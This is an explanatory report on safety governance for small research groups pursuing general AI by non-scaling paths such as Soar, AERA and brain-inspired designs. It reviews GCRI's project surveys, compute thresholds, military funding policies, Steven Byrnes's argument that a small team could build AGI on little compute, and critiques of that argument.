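# Safety governance for small research groups pursuing alternative paths to general AI

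## Who these groups are and what surveys found about their safety work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and learn across a wide range of domains, roughly as people can. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pursue it mainly by scaling large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and improve with more data and computing power. Some smaller projects take other paths. Some try to reproduce how the brain learns, some design a complete mind from parts such as memory and attention, and some evolve programs by testing variants and keeping the best. Most of these projects have fewer than 50 full-time staff, and a few are one person's hobby.

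For a group like this, safety governance means deciding what to publish, what to keep secure, how to judge whether the work is becoming dangerous, and whether outsiders get a say. Legislators and the big companies have written a lot about these decisions since 2023, nearly all of it with large language models in mind. There is much less evidence about small groups. The broadest evidence comes from two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a US think tank, which counted AGI projects in 2017 and 2020.

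### Three paths besides scaling

Language models are the baseline for comparison. A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output. They start out random, and the developer adjusts them using an enormous body of text until the model predicts each next word well. Nearly everything the finished model can do is stored in those weights, so a thief who copies them has the model. Better models have mostly required larger networks, more data and longer training runs, which makes frontier training expensive.

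People learn from far less data than a language model does, so researchers on brain-inspired projects try to work out which learning algorithms the brain uses and then run them on ordinary chips. A well-known example is Numenta's Hierarchical Temporal Memory, which is based on co-founder Jeff Hawkins's theory that the neocortex stores sequences of inputs and constantly predicts the next one. The Thousand Brains Project carries Hawkins's ideas further. A more literal version of the approach is to try to simulate brain tissue in detail, as the Blue Brain project in Lausanne did.

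A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind. The standard example is Soar, which researchers have used since 1983. The computer scientist John Laird leads the project at the University of Michigan. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes Soar as a set of fixed building blocks for agents whose abilities approach those of people. A working memory holds the current situation, which consists of sensor data, goals, and intermediate results. Three long-term memories hold skills (as if-then rules), facts about the world, and past experiences.

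In each cycle of Soar, all rules whose conditions match the contents of working memory fire in parallel. Some rules propose operators, which are possible actions or steps of thought, and others rate the proposals. Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure picks one operator, and other rules carry it out. In Laird's example, the agent has to build a tower of blocks on a particular spot. One rule proposes moving any clear block off the block beneath it and onto the table. A second rejects the move if the block already belongs to the tower. A third sends the command to the robot's arm.

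Soar declares an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, when several proposals tie, or when the agent has chosen an operator it doesn't know how to carry out. It then opens a substate, in which the same cycle works out what to do, perhaps by planning ahead or recalling a similar episode. A mechanism called chunking turns the outcome into a new rule, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the reasoning next time. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which applies these older designs to language models, likens this to an agent "effectively updating its source code". The comparison is a little strong, because the agent adds rules but doesn't change the underlying architecture, which Laird's team wrote in C and C++. Anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself or its successors, would want to know exactly which parts of a given design the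 agent can change.

Evolutionary methods search for a program or network instead of designing one by hand. The software makes variants, scores each on a task, keeps the better ones and varies those again. MOSES, a component of the open-source Hyperon architecture, searches for small programs in this way. *AGI Projects Survey* (kagvi13, 2025), an informal list by one person, lists MOSES alongside Hyperon's semantic memory and its engine for reasoning under uncertainty, so a single project can belong to two families.

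Work on alternative paths has also become less separate from work on language models. Soar's 2025 publication list includes several papers by Laird and colleagues that connect cognitive architectures to language models. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines the use of language models to write models for Soar and for ACT-R, the other long-lived architecture of this kind. A group whose central method does not depend on scaling can therefore still rent access to a frontier model for part of its work.

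These paths differ from scaling in how much publishing reveals, which matters for governance. The value of Soar or MOSES lies mostly in an idea about how to build the system and the code that implements it, which a paper or public repository gives away completely. A frontier company can publish a paper on its methods and still keep its weights private.

### Frameworks, thresholds and coverage

A frontier safety framework is a company's written statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it commits to do if it finds them. These capabilities include giving substantial help with biological weapons and carrying out AI research without people. The company might commit to tightening security or holding back a release. The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a company that never writes one has no such commitments to follow.

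A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have all set such thresholds. They are appealing because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, an outsider can check it roughly against the hardware, and for language models it has tracked capability fairly well.

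A training compute figure means very little for Soar. People write much of a Soar agent's knowledge as rules, and the agent learns more while it runs, so there is no single large training run to measure. An evolutionary search uses compute to test many candidates, and it is unclear which of those operations count as training the winner.

A rule that applies only above a compute threshold will therefore probably not cover these groups. That exemption is appropriate if dangerous capability always needs a great deal of compute. But if some other method could produce it on a small budget, the exempt groups include the ones that most need watching, and what they do voluntarily about safety becomes important. The GCRI surveys tried to measure this voluntary work.

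### How the surveys counted

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. It was the first attempt to describe the field by its goals, institutions and attitude to safety; earlier surveys had compared technical designs. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 projects with a presence in 37 countries.

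The increase from 45 projects to 72 came mostly from better searching, and the field barely changed in size. For the second survey, the team added Crunchbase, a database of companies, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers. These three sources supplied 26 of the 39 newly listed projects. Using what it had learned, the team revised its 2017 count to 70 projects, of which 57 were still active in 2020. Another 15 had started since 2017.

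The surveys draw only on public papers, project websites, press articles, published interviews and LinkedIn pages. The team searched mainly in English, between June and September 2020, and did not interview anyone from the projects. They counted a project as active if it had shown any visible activity in the previous three years. They left out deep learning work unless the people doing it said they were trying to build AGI, because there was too much to review project by project. They also set aside 39 groups that used the term AGI to describe themselves but showed little sign of working on it.

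The survey probably misses two kinds of project. The first is projects that aren't yet public. Six of those active in 2017 became public only later, and Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that about as many were hidden in 2020. The second, probably larger, gap is Chinese projects. The survey lists five projects led from China and finds no government aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who study Chinese scientific publications, reached a rather different view. According to CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, China's 2017 national AI plan names general AI as a key to leading the field and treats brain-inspired AI as a path towards it. CSET's one-page summary of that study describes the move towards broadly capable AI as a matter of state policy. An English-language search for small brain-inspired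 groups would miss much of this Chinese work.

The team recorded seven attributes for each project: type of institution, open code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement on safety, and size. It did not record technical method, so the surveys cannot show whether brain-inspired groups take more care than evolutionary ones. The 72 projects include DeepMind and OpenAI as well as people working alone.

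The team classified projects by size, mainly using the number of full-time staff, though funding, publications and part-time staff could move a project up or down. They counted 30 small projects (roughly 5 or fewer people), 23 small-medium (5 to 15), 13 medium (15 to 30), 2 medium-large (30 to 50) and 4 large (50 or more). The large projects were Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI. On paper, 68 of the 72 projects therefore had fewer than 50 staff. However, the team measured only the part of an organisation that worked on AGI, so they classified Tencent's AI lab as small-medium and Microsoft's research group as medium-large, although neither is small in any sense that matters to a regulator.

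Most of the 72 projects counted in 2020 were based at least partly at companies. Private corporations hosted all or part of 39 projects and listed companies six. Academic institutions hosted all or part of 15, nonprofits six and governments three, while seven projects had no institution. Four projects are counted twice because they spanned two types. The most common stated goal was benefiting humanity (38 projects), followed by advancing knowledge (26). Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 were based at companies, which suggests that stated goals are not fully reliable.

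Of the projects surveyed, 33 had openly available code, five shared it on request, and 34 had none that the team could find. Academic projects were much more open, with 11 of 15 sharing code, compared with 14 of 39 in private companies. A project counted as sharing code if it released any AGI-related code at all. The coding didn't record motives, but Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that most of the closed projects had commercial reasons. They also saw no sign that the then-current debate about responsible publishing in AI had changed anyone's practice. A few projects took a public position. SingularityNET, MARAGI and DeepBrainz argued for open code as a way of democratising AGI, while the Human Brain Project worried about what militaries might do with it.

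### What the safety codes measured

The survey team gave each project one of four codes for safety. "Active" projects had dedicated efforts to address the safety of AGI, while "moderate" ones acknowledged the issue but had no dedicated effort. "Dismissive" projects argued that the concerns were wrong or misguided, and a project was "unspecified" if the team found too little information to judge. The table's first column covers the projects that the 2017 survey found, and the second covers all projects now known to have been active in 2017. Both columns use the 2020 coding rules.

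| Safety code | 45 projects found in 2017 | 70 projects active in 2017 | 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |

In 2020, a quarter of the projects had safety work under way, and just over half had published nothing the survey team could classify. On a comparable basis, the share rated active or moderate on safety rose from 39% to 42% in three years.

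Fitzgerald and colleagues read these figures as strong evidence of widespread neglect, though they grant that some projects may attend to safety in private. That possibility deserves more weight than they give it. If a company has three employees and a single web page, its silence about AGI safety is weak evidence of anything. The company may be indifferent, may believe AGI is decades off, or may just not have written down its thinking on safety.

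The individual entries also show that the survey could code a project on little evidence. Susaro, effectively a one-man company, was coded active because its website promised systems with "an unprecedented degree of safety". Its founder, Richard Loosemore, had also published an article calling a class of AI doomsday scenarios logically incoherent, but the survey coded projects that were both active and dismissive as active. Vicarious, a well-funded robotics company in San Francisco, was coded active because it had published a page of principles saying that it would deal with many safety issues as it developed its products. AGi3 was coded moderate because its founder had mentioned risks and dangers in a 2015 interview. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company, was coded dismissive because a founder had said in a video that AGI was no threat to humanity and was instead "a mirror that's held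 up to our civilization".

The rules could also be too strict. AIBrain's chief scientist, Steve Omohundro, had worked on AI safety before, but not for AIBrain, so the company was still classed as unspecified. In 2020 the team found that it had overlooked a paper from Leabra, an academic brain-modelling project, and moved the project from unspecified to moderate.

The surveys quote and link to their evidence, so readers can dispute any entry. But the 18 projects counted as active are those that said something substantial in public. The survey did not record tests, security measures, or decisions to withhold results. It also had no code for frontier safety frameworks, which did not yet exist.

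### The clusters

The 2020 survey identifies two main clusters based on these attributes. The first is corporate projects that say they want to benefit humanity and are active on safety. The second is academic projects that want to advance knowledge and show no safety work, many of which receive money from military research agencies. Baum found the same split in the 2017 survey. GCRI's web page on the 2020 results adds a third cluster of small private companies with various goals and no safety work. This cluster is the most relevant to small groups, and the 2017 survey missed most of its members.

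The difference between companies and universities is smaller than the description suggests. Of the 42 projects based purely in companies, 19 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) based purely in universities. Recoding one academic project would close the gap, and the Leabra correction was a recoding of that kind. Stated goals separate the projects somewhat better. Of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals, 11 engaged with safety in some form, compared with 4 of the 11 with purely intellectual goals. That is still a difference of only a few projects, and part of it may be circular, since a page about benefiting humanity is the kind of page that tends to mention safety.

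The finding that 23 purely corporate projects neither did safety work nor acknowledged the issue seems more solid. These projects made up almost a third of the list. Many were too small to have anything like a university ethics board that might question their work.

### Soar, AERA and military money

Soar is an example from the academic cluster. The survey codes it as a medium-sized project with an intellectual goal, open code, military connections and no identifiable position on AGI safety. On Soar's home page, its developers say they intend it to support all the capabilities that a general intelligent agent requires, and they thank DARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research for their continued support.

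That support goes back decades. *The Soar User's Manual* (Laird, Congdon and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges 1990s contracts with DARPA (then ARPA) and Navy laboratories for earlier versions of the manual. *Research in Architectural Approaches to the Integration of Empirical, Analytic, and Episodic Learning* (Laird, 2005), held in the Pentagon's technical library, is the final report on a year of work on how Soar learns. The sponsors have been open about what they want from the field. The Office of Naval Research's *Hybrid Neurocognitive Architectures for Human Systems Design* anticipates autonomous systems that can reason about "adversaries that perceive and act in a dynamic battlespace", and more faithful computer models of individual soldiers.

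A spin-off company, SoarTech, sells applications. Navy SBIR's *A Cognitive Architecture for Naval Mine Countermeasures (MCM)* (2012) describes one of them, a small-business project to help naval staff weigh risk, time and the commander's intent when clearing mines. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that nine of the 72 projects had military connections, most of which were funding for basic research, and that SoarTech's applications made tactical improvements to things the military already did. They saw no military pursuing AGI for strategic advantage, but noted that such a programme would be secret.

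Defence contracts can carry their own security and review requirements, which the survey did not record, so military funding does not show that a project is unsafe. Soar has aimed at general intelligence for forty years, made its code available to anyone and worked for armed forces, but two diligent surveys found nothing published by the project that they could classify as a view on AGI safety.

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, comes from a similar academic setting but differs on safety. Kristinn Thórisson leads it at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), and he wants both to understand the mind and to build a practical AGI. The 2020 survey estimated that the project had roughly 5 to 15 staff and found no open code. The survey coded AERA as active on safety because the group had written about keeping an AGI safe while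 it improves itself. The group argued that certain design principles would make this easy, which many safety researchers would dispute.

AERA was also one of only two projects in the survey with a definite "no" for military connections. The other was the Human Brain Project, which got a "no" because its European Union funding allowed only civilian work. The team could not tell for 61 projects. AERA's "no" is based on a written policy, which IIIM (2015) announced in August of that year as the first research policy to repudiate technology intended for military operations. IIIM said that all its employees and its whole board supported the policy. Thórisson's stated reason for it was that AI can be abused to everyone's detriment and can worsen tensions between groups.

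The current version of IIIM's *A Civilian A.I. Policy* dates from April 2025. The institute will not take on work intended to injure people, invade their privacy, violate their human rights, break the law or prepare for war. It will not accept military funding or collaborate with any organisation that the military controls or even partly funds. For civilian institutions with some history of military projects, it applies what it calls a 5-15 rule and will not work with an institution if military money paid for 15% or more of its projects over the past five years.

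A company whose customers are mainly the research laboratories of the armed services would clearly fail IIIM's test, but Soar's university project is a harder case. IIIM defines military funding as money "explicitly intended for furthering a military agenda", and readers could disagree about whether an Office of Naval Research grant for basic work on memory and learning meets that definition. At a large university, the 15% would also be calculated across a very long list of projects.

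Still, the policy is specific enough to debate, unlike most statements in the survey. A ten-person group can adopt a rule like this at no cost except the grants it turns down, and outsiders can check compliance from the acknowledgements in its papers. But the policy covers only who funds the work and what the work is for. It doesn't address losing control of a system, deciding whether to publish a result, or what happens when someone else downloads the code. When a group's code is open, its choice of funders doesn't limit what others build with it. Soar's 2025 publication list, for example, includes a framework that J. Hu and three co-authors built on Soar for understanding missions in groups of cooperating drones.

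### What has changed since 2020

The surveys now describe a past state of the field. Of the 45 projects in the first survey, 12 had become inactive by the second. Microsoft bought Maluuba, a Montréal company, and dissolved it. SNePS, at Buffalo, ended when its leaders retired, and DSO-CA, at Singapore's defence laboratory, ended when its leader left. The heads of several other academic projects moved on to different work. Projects this small often depend on one person, and when that person leaves, the code usually stays online without anyone to apply their views on safety.

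Some of the 72 projects have also closed or been acquired. Uber closed its AI lab in 2020, and the lab was listed only because it had been active within the three-year window. Alphabet, Google's parent, acquired Vicarious in 2022. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain in 2024. OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the four large projects in a table of mostly tiny ones, have become frontier developers too large to compare meaningfully with the rest. Soar continues, IIIM still maintains its policy, and Hyperon is under active development, according to kagvi13's July 2025 list.

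No later count of the same kind seems to exist. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) covers paths to general AI in only one country. The list by kagvi13 is a selection of notable projects and is not meant to be complete. The Millennium Project, a think tank on the future, still cited 72 projects in 37 countries in a later submission to the United Nations. Nobody has published a figure for how many small groups are pursuing AGI by other paths in 2026, or for how many of them have a safety policy.

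In their 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that policy may do best to focus on the largest projects, because these had over a hundred times the staff of the smallest. Compute thresholds have since had roughly that effect. But Fitzgerald and colleagues also allow that a small, underfunded group might get lucky and build the first AGI. They did not estimate how likely that is, and they left assessing the projects' capabilities to future work.

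## The argument that a small team could build AGI with little computing power

Fitzgerald and colleagues allowed that a lucky small group might build AGI. Steven Byrnes (2025) went further in *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that a small group is the most likely source of the first AGI. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AGI, which uses the same kinds of learning algorithm as the human brain. He posted the essay in June 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate ideas. "Foom" is forum slang for AI that quickly goes from unimpressive to superintelligent. By superintelligence, he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain.

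Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance disagree with him and expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. Rules aimed at companies with giant data centres cover most of the danger if the majority is right, but they cover the wrong people if Byrnes is. The groups in GCRI's surveys also matter much less if the majority is right. Some steps of his argument have much better support than others.

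### The cortex as an existence proof

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain. Byrnes describes it as roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, which all run more or less the same learning algorithm and start from random settings. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from that algorithm. Even if it doesn't, he argues, the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design, unmodified, went on to invent farming, science and rockets, which had little to do with life on the savannah.

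Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that companies make up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering. Nobody knows what the core is. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex and have built only toy simulations from them. Byrnes argues that if one of the theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does.

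Some such algorithm very likely exists, since people are generally intelligent and brains must be running something, but it may not be simple. One commenter under the essay pointed out that the genome has room for, say, 20 separate innovations, each hard to find and each making an AI somewhat smarter. Evolution works by small local changes, so each innovation was probably useful on its own, and researchers rebuilding the brain's algorithm would then get partial versions that partly work. Another commenter replied that the order of rebuilding matters, since someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place.

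A third commenter doubted that the cortex holds a secret, citing the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also noted that several newer network designs roughly match the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, but don't clearly beat it. This could mean that most remaining gains come from scale. Nobody can settle the question without a working theory of the cortex, so the idea that the algorithm is simple remains a conjecture.

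### The estimate of one gaming GPU

A GPU is a graphics chip, and the same kind of chip trains neural networks. Byrnes guesses that human-level AGI running at human speed would need something like one consumer gaming GPU, even for training from scratch. He also says that it would take a thousandth of the compute that companies were using to train language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2×10²² FLOP. An H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten of them at full speed would need

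2×10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2×10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days.

That is close to the "couple weeks" he expects for training from random settings to adult human level. He thinks researchers would use about ten H100s, because a run on a single gaming card might take many months. 2×10²² FLOP is below every compute threshold that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have set.

The number comes from Byrnes's opinions about what the brain computes, which he set out in an earlier post. He doesn't defend it in this essay, but he does point out that the relationship between compute and performance can differ greatly between learning algorithms, as it does between the transformer and its predecessor, the LSTM. This is a good reason not to assume that another method would need the same amount of compute as language models, but it doesn't show that the method would need less.

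The number could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion. One commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3×10²³ FLOP, 15 times the figure above, and estimated that it cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 in 2030. A ten-person company could pay that. But if the guess is too low by a factor of 10,000, the project needs a frontier company's budget. Another commenter argued that FLOP is the wrong measure, because the brain's strength lies in passing signals across a huge number of connections. That commenter estimated that matching one brain would take 5,000 GPUs, but got the figure from a chatbot and had not checked it.

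### Thirty person-years, and the reply from Ryan Greenblatt

In the estimate that matters most for governance, Byrnes puts the research needed to get from a new approach's first impressive, AGI-like results to superintelligence at only 0 to 30 person-years. By contrast, he says *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about language models, implies millions of person-years for the same gap. He expects the gap to last 0 to 2 years in calendar time. At the low end, a single training run would reach both milestones, perhaps within a week.

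Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before those 30 person-years, while the approach still looks irrelevant, so he is not claiming that 30 person-years from today would be enough. He guesses that the new paradigm is 5 to 25 years away. He expects that until shortly before the end it will look like probabilistic programming does now, with some enthusiasts, a few good benchmark results and a handful of niche products. Several projects in GCRI's surveys also fit that description.

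Byrnes expects the gap to be short because a brain-like system would learn differently from a language model. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which takes them a long way quickly, but he thinks imitation can't take them beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system has to work its way up from nothing. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but little more is needed to take it far beyond any human. Developers could then add neurons, run the system faster, or copy it and merge what the copies learned. They could also draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers about the details of the brain once they understood the outline of how it works. AI that improves itself might shorten the process further, but Byrnes's argument does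 not depend on it.

In the longest critical comment under the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that a crude version of a method comes before an efficient one. If an efficient version can train on a gaming GPU, a version a thousand times less efficient can train on a cluster, and someone with a cluster will probably try that first. He expects a much larger machine to have automated big chunks of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. A method with a simple core can also be slow to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet they took years to develop.

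He also questions the AlphaZero comparison. From published results, he estimates that a tenfold increase in compute moved the program up by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. At that rate, going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI catching up with top human experts, he expects a slower rate of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000 times more compute. A small team might find 30 times more compute, but 40,000 times more is out of reach unless better algorithms make up most of the difference.

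Greenblatt also suggested that developers would combine an early brain-like system with imitation of human data, or with a language model, because this would produce useful results sooner. The new method would then enter the existing trend gradually. Byrnes replied that reflexive imitation would probably interfere. A language model trained on a confusing remark learns to repeat it, whereas a person would ask what it means. He added that his estimate only counts from the point when the new approach does impressive things that language models can't, so a long period of weak hybrids would not contradict it.

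That reply saves the estimate but makes it less informative about the algorithm. If the clock starts when a new approach overtakes language models, each improvement in language models delays the start and shortens the remaining distance to superintelligence, whatever the algorithm is like. This also matters for policy, because the better language models become, the longer a rival method will look pointless to outsiders, including regulators, and the less warning they will get if it works. Greenblatt's objection about crude versions on large clusters still seems to me the strongest in the exchange, and Byrnes answers it mainly by saying that he can't see what would hold the crude versions back.

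### Why nobody has found it yet

A common reply to Byrnes is that, given the money at stake, someone would already have found a much better method if one existed. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

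Byrnes's best-known example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof would earn $1 million and lasting fame, but nobody had found one by June 2025. He used it to show that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time simply because it is hard, even if the solution might look elegant in hindsight.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Part of Byrnes's point still holds, since a proof existed all along despite more than 150 years of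 failed attempts to find one, but it is less clear whether the proof is elegant. The first version ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used computer checks to confirm a version posted five days later in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). That version had 76,000 lines, though the length of a formal proof is only a rough guide to how complicated its ideas are.

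But the way the proof was found counts against another part of his case. He had predicted that language models would help researchers as Google or a programming library does, and would not become autonomous researchers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which is a larger role than any programming library has played.

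### Whether language models get there first

Byrnes believes that language models will never scale to superintelligence, but he does not argue for this in the essay. He says he could be wrong and that everyone will probably find out quite soon. He sets a high bar for AGI, requiring that an AI be able to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention.

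Language models have improved quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models do more than imitate, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding correct answers. Byrnes responds in a later post that *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. One commenter on the post thought the evidence supported only a weaker claim, that models get their basic concepts from imitation and that RL then shapes them to varying degrees.

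For this objection, how far the ability goes matters more than where it comes from. Byrnes expected imitation to stop at existing human knowledge, and a proof that no human had found goes beyond that. Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a computer can check the answer. Running a company for several years offers no such check, and a proof made with a mathematician's guidance does not meet Byrnes's bar for AGI. Still, his confidence that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm looks less justified than it did in 2025.

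A related objection is that AI agents built on language models will discover the new method themselves. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), written before the Riemann proof, leaves open whether AI can make the kind of conceptual leap that reorganises a field. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar worry, which they call the abstraction barrier, and doubt that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. The Riemann proof doesn't settle this, because mathematicians had stated the problem in familiar terms long ago.

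But a new learning algorithm might not require a leap of that size. If Byrnes is right that training takes very little computing power, then so do experiments, and a company with many AI agents could try thousands of candidate algorithms, which would make the method easier to find. A frontier company would then probably make the discovery, because those companies have the most agents, and they already have safety commitments and legal duties. A small group can rent the same models, though. Byrnes also says that he doesn't much care who makes the discovery, because he is concerned about what happens afterward, when many others could repeat the work.

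### Sudden or gradual change

Google DeepMind's safety planning assumes that the current paradigm continues. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work there, think true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict, and expect them mainly when improvements to the current paradigm reach a limit.

The history of language models suggests that a new method may also be hard to recognise. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the measured progress in training algorithms came from a few innovations whose advantage grows with compute. The transformer is one example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites figures from that study showing that an LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same performance at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 28 times as much at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and, by extrapolation, about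 91 times as much at the scale of the original 2017 work. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such innovations can look modest in small experiments, which makes them hard to identify before someone commits a lot of compute. If a new paradigm behaves the same way, a small group might have the right idea but be unable to tell, or to convince anyone else, until someone paid for a large training run.

Those numbers can also support Byrnes. An H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations in about a second, so a tiny experiment could have shown a sixfold advantage. The warning about small experiments better fits the second large innovation, the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. The rule made almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but gave a gain of ten times or more at frontier scale, so nobody with a small budget would have had much reason to notice it.

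Byrnes returned to the subject in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), partly in answer to Greenblatt. He describes an old disagreement between people who think a method quickly gets close to its best possible efficiency once it is known, and people who think it has a long tail of improvements that take many thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. If the second view is right, any new paradigm would start slowly, and for years only large clusters could run it. Byrnes holds the first view and thinks the evidence from language models mostly supports it. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer have raised efficiency less than tenfold in total.

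Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He guesses that this reduction could break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from engineering and only 5 from better learning algorithms. He says he has no experience training language models and that the analogy isn't strong evidence either way.

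Other estimates are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability will fall about 20-fold in a year, with a range of 2-fold to 200-fold. The paper comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AGI. Byrnes counts only changes to the learning algorithm, whereas the MIRI figure also includes gains from better data. But the MIRI figure is more relevant to how soon a small group could copy a frontier result.

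Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI would change even faster than language models did, because it wouldn't need the data or compute that they do. This assumes an answer to the disputed question of how much compute AGI would need. If the brain's algorithm, like the transformer, works better with more compute, the first impressive version will probably appear on a large cluster.

### Barnett's count of 36 innovations

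*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a July 2025 study by Peter Barnett of MIRI, examines how much hardware important ideas have needed in the past. Barnett listed 36 innovations that the developers of two open language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. From the original papers, he estimated the total FLOP of the reported experiments and the speed of the hardware. The table gives some of his figures, with the speed converted at 1,000 trillion operations per second for each H100.

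| Innovation | What it does | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic network design | 4×10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Saves memory when training on many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P (2021) | Splits training across many chips | Negligible | About 480 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the transformer | 6.2×10²⁰ | 2.5 |
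| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 3.9×10²³ | Not known |

Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors did not need to train a whole model to check the result. Several, including ZeRO and PTD-P, still needed a large cluster for short tests, so a small group could not have developed them at home.

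Barnett also estimated that about half the innovations would still have been possible if regulators had limited each project to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to hardware equal to eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might have more effect.

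The transformer is the most striking example for small groups, because this very important algorithmic insight came from hardware that a hobbyist could now afford. Its inventors ran all their experiments on one machine with eight GPUs of the time, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. The experiments used a five-hundredth of the 2×10²² FLOP that Byrnes's estimate implies for training AGI. However, they gave only a hint of what the design could do, and GPT-4's training later used about 500,000 times as much compute.

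The study is only indirect evidence about new paradigms, because Barnett started from two successful language models and worked backwards. His list includes only innovations that proved useful in a language model, so it could not include an idea that leads to a different kind of AI, or one that looked promising and then failed at scale. Barnett also left out failed experiments and the earlier research behind each paper, which for brain-like AGI would include decades of neuroscience. He counted compute, not labor, so the study can't be used to check Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years.

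Barnett adds that strict caps might push researchers towards ideas that need less compute. A policy meant to slow language models could therefore send people and money to the alternative paths.

### What Byrnes's argument implies for governance

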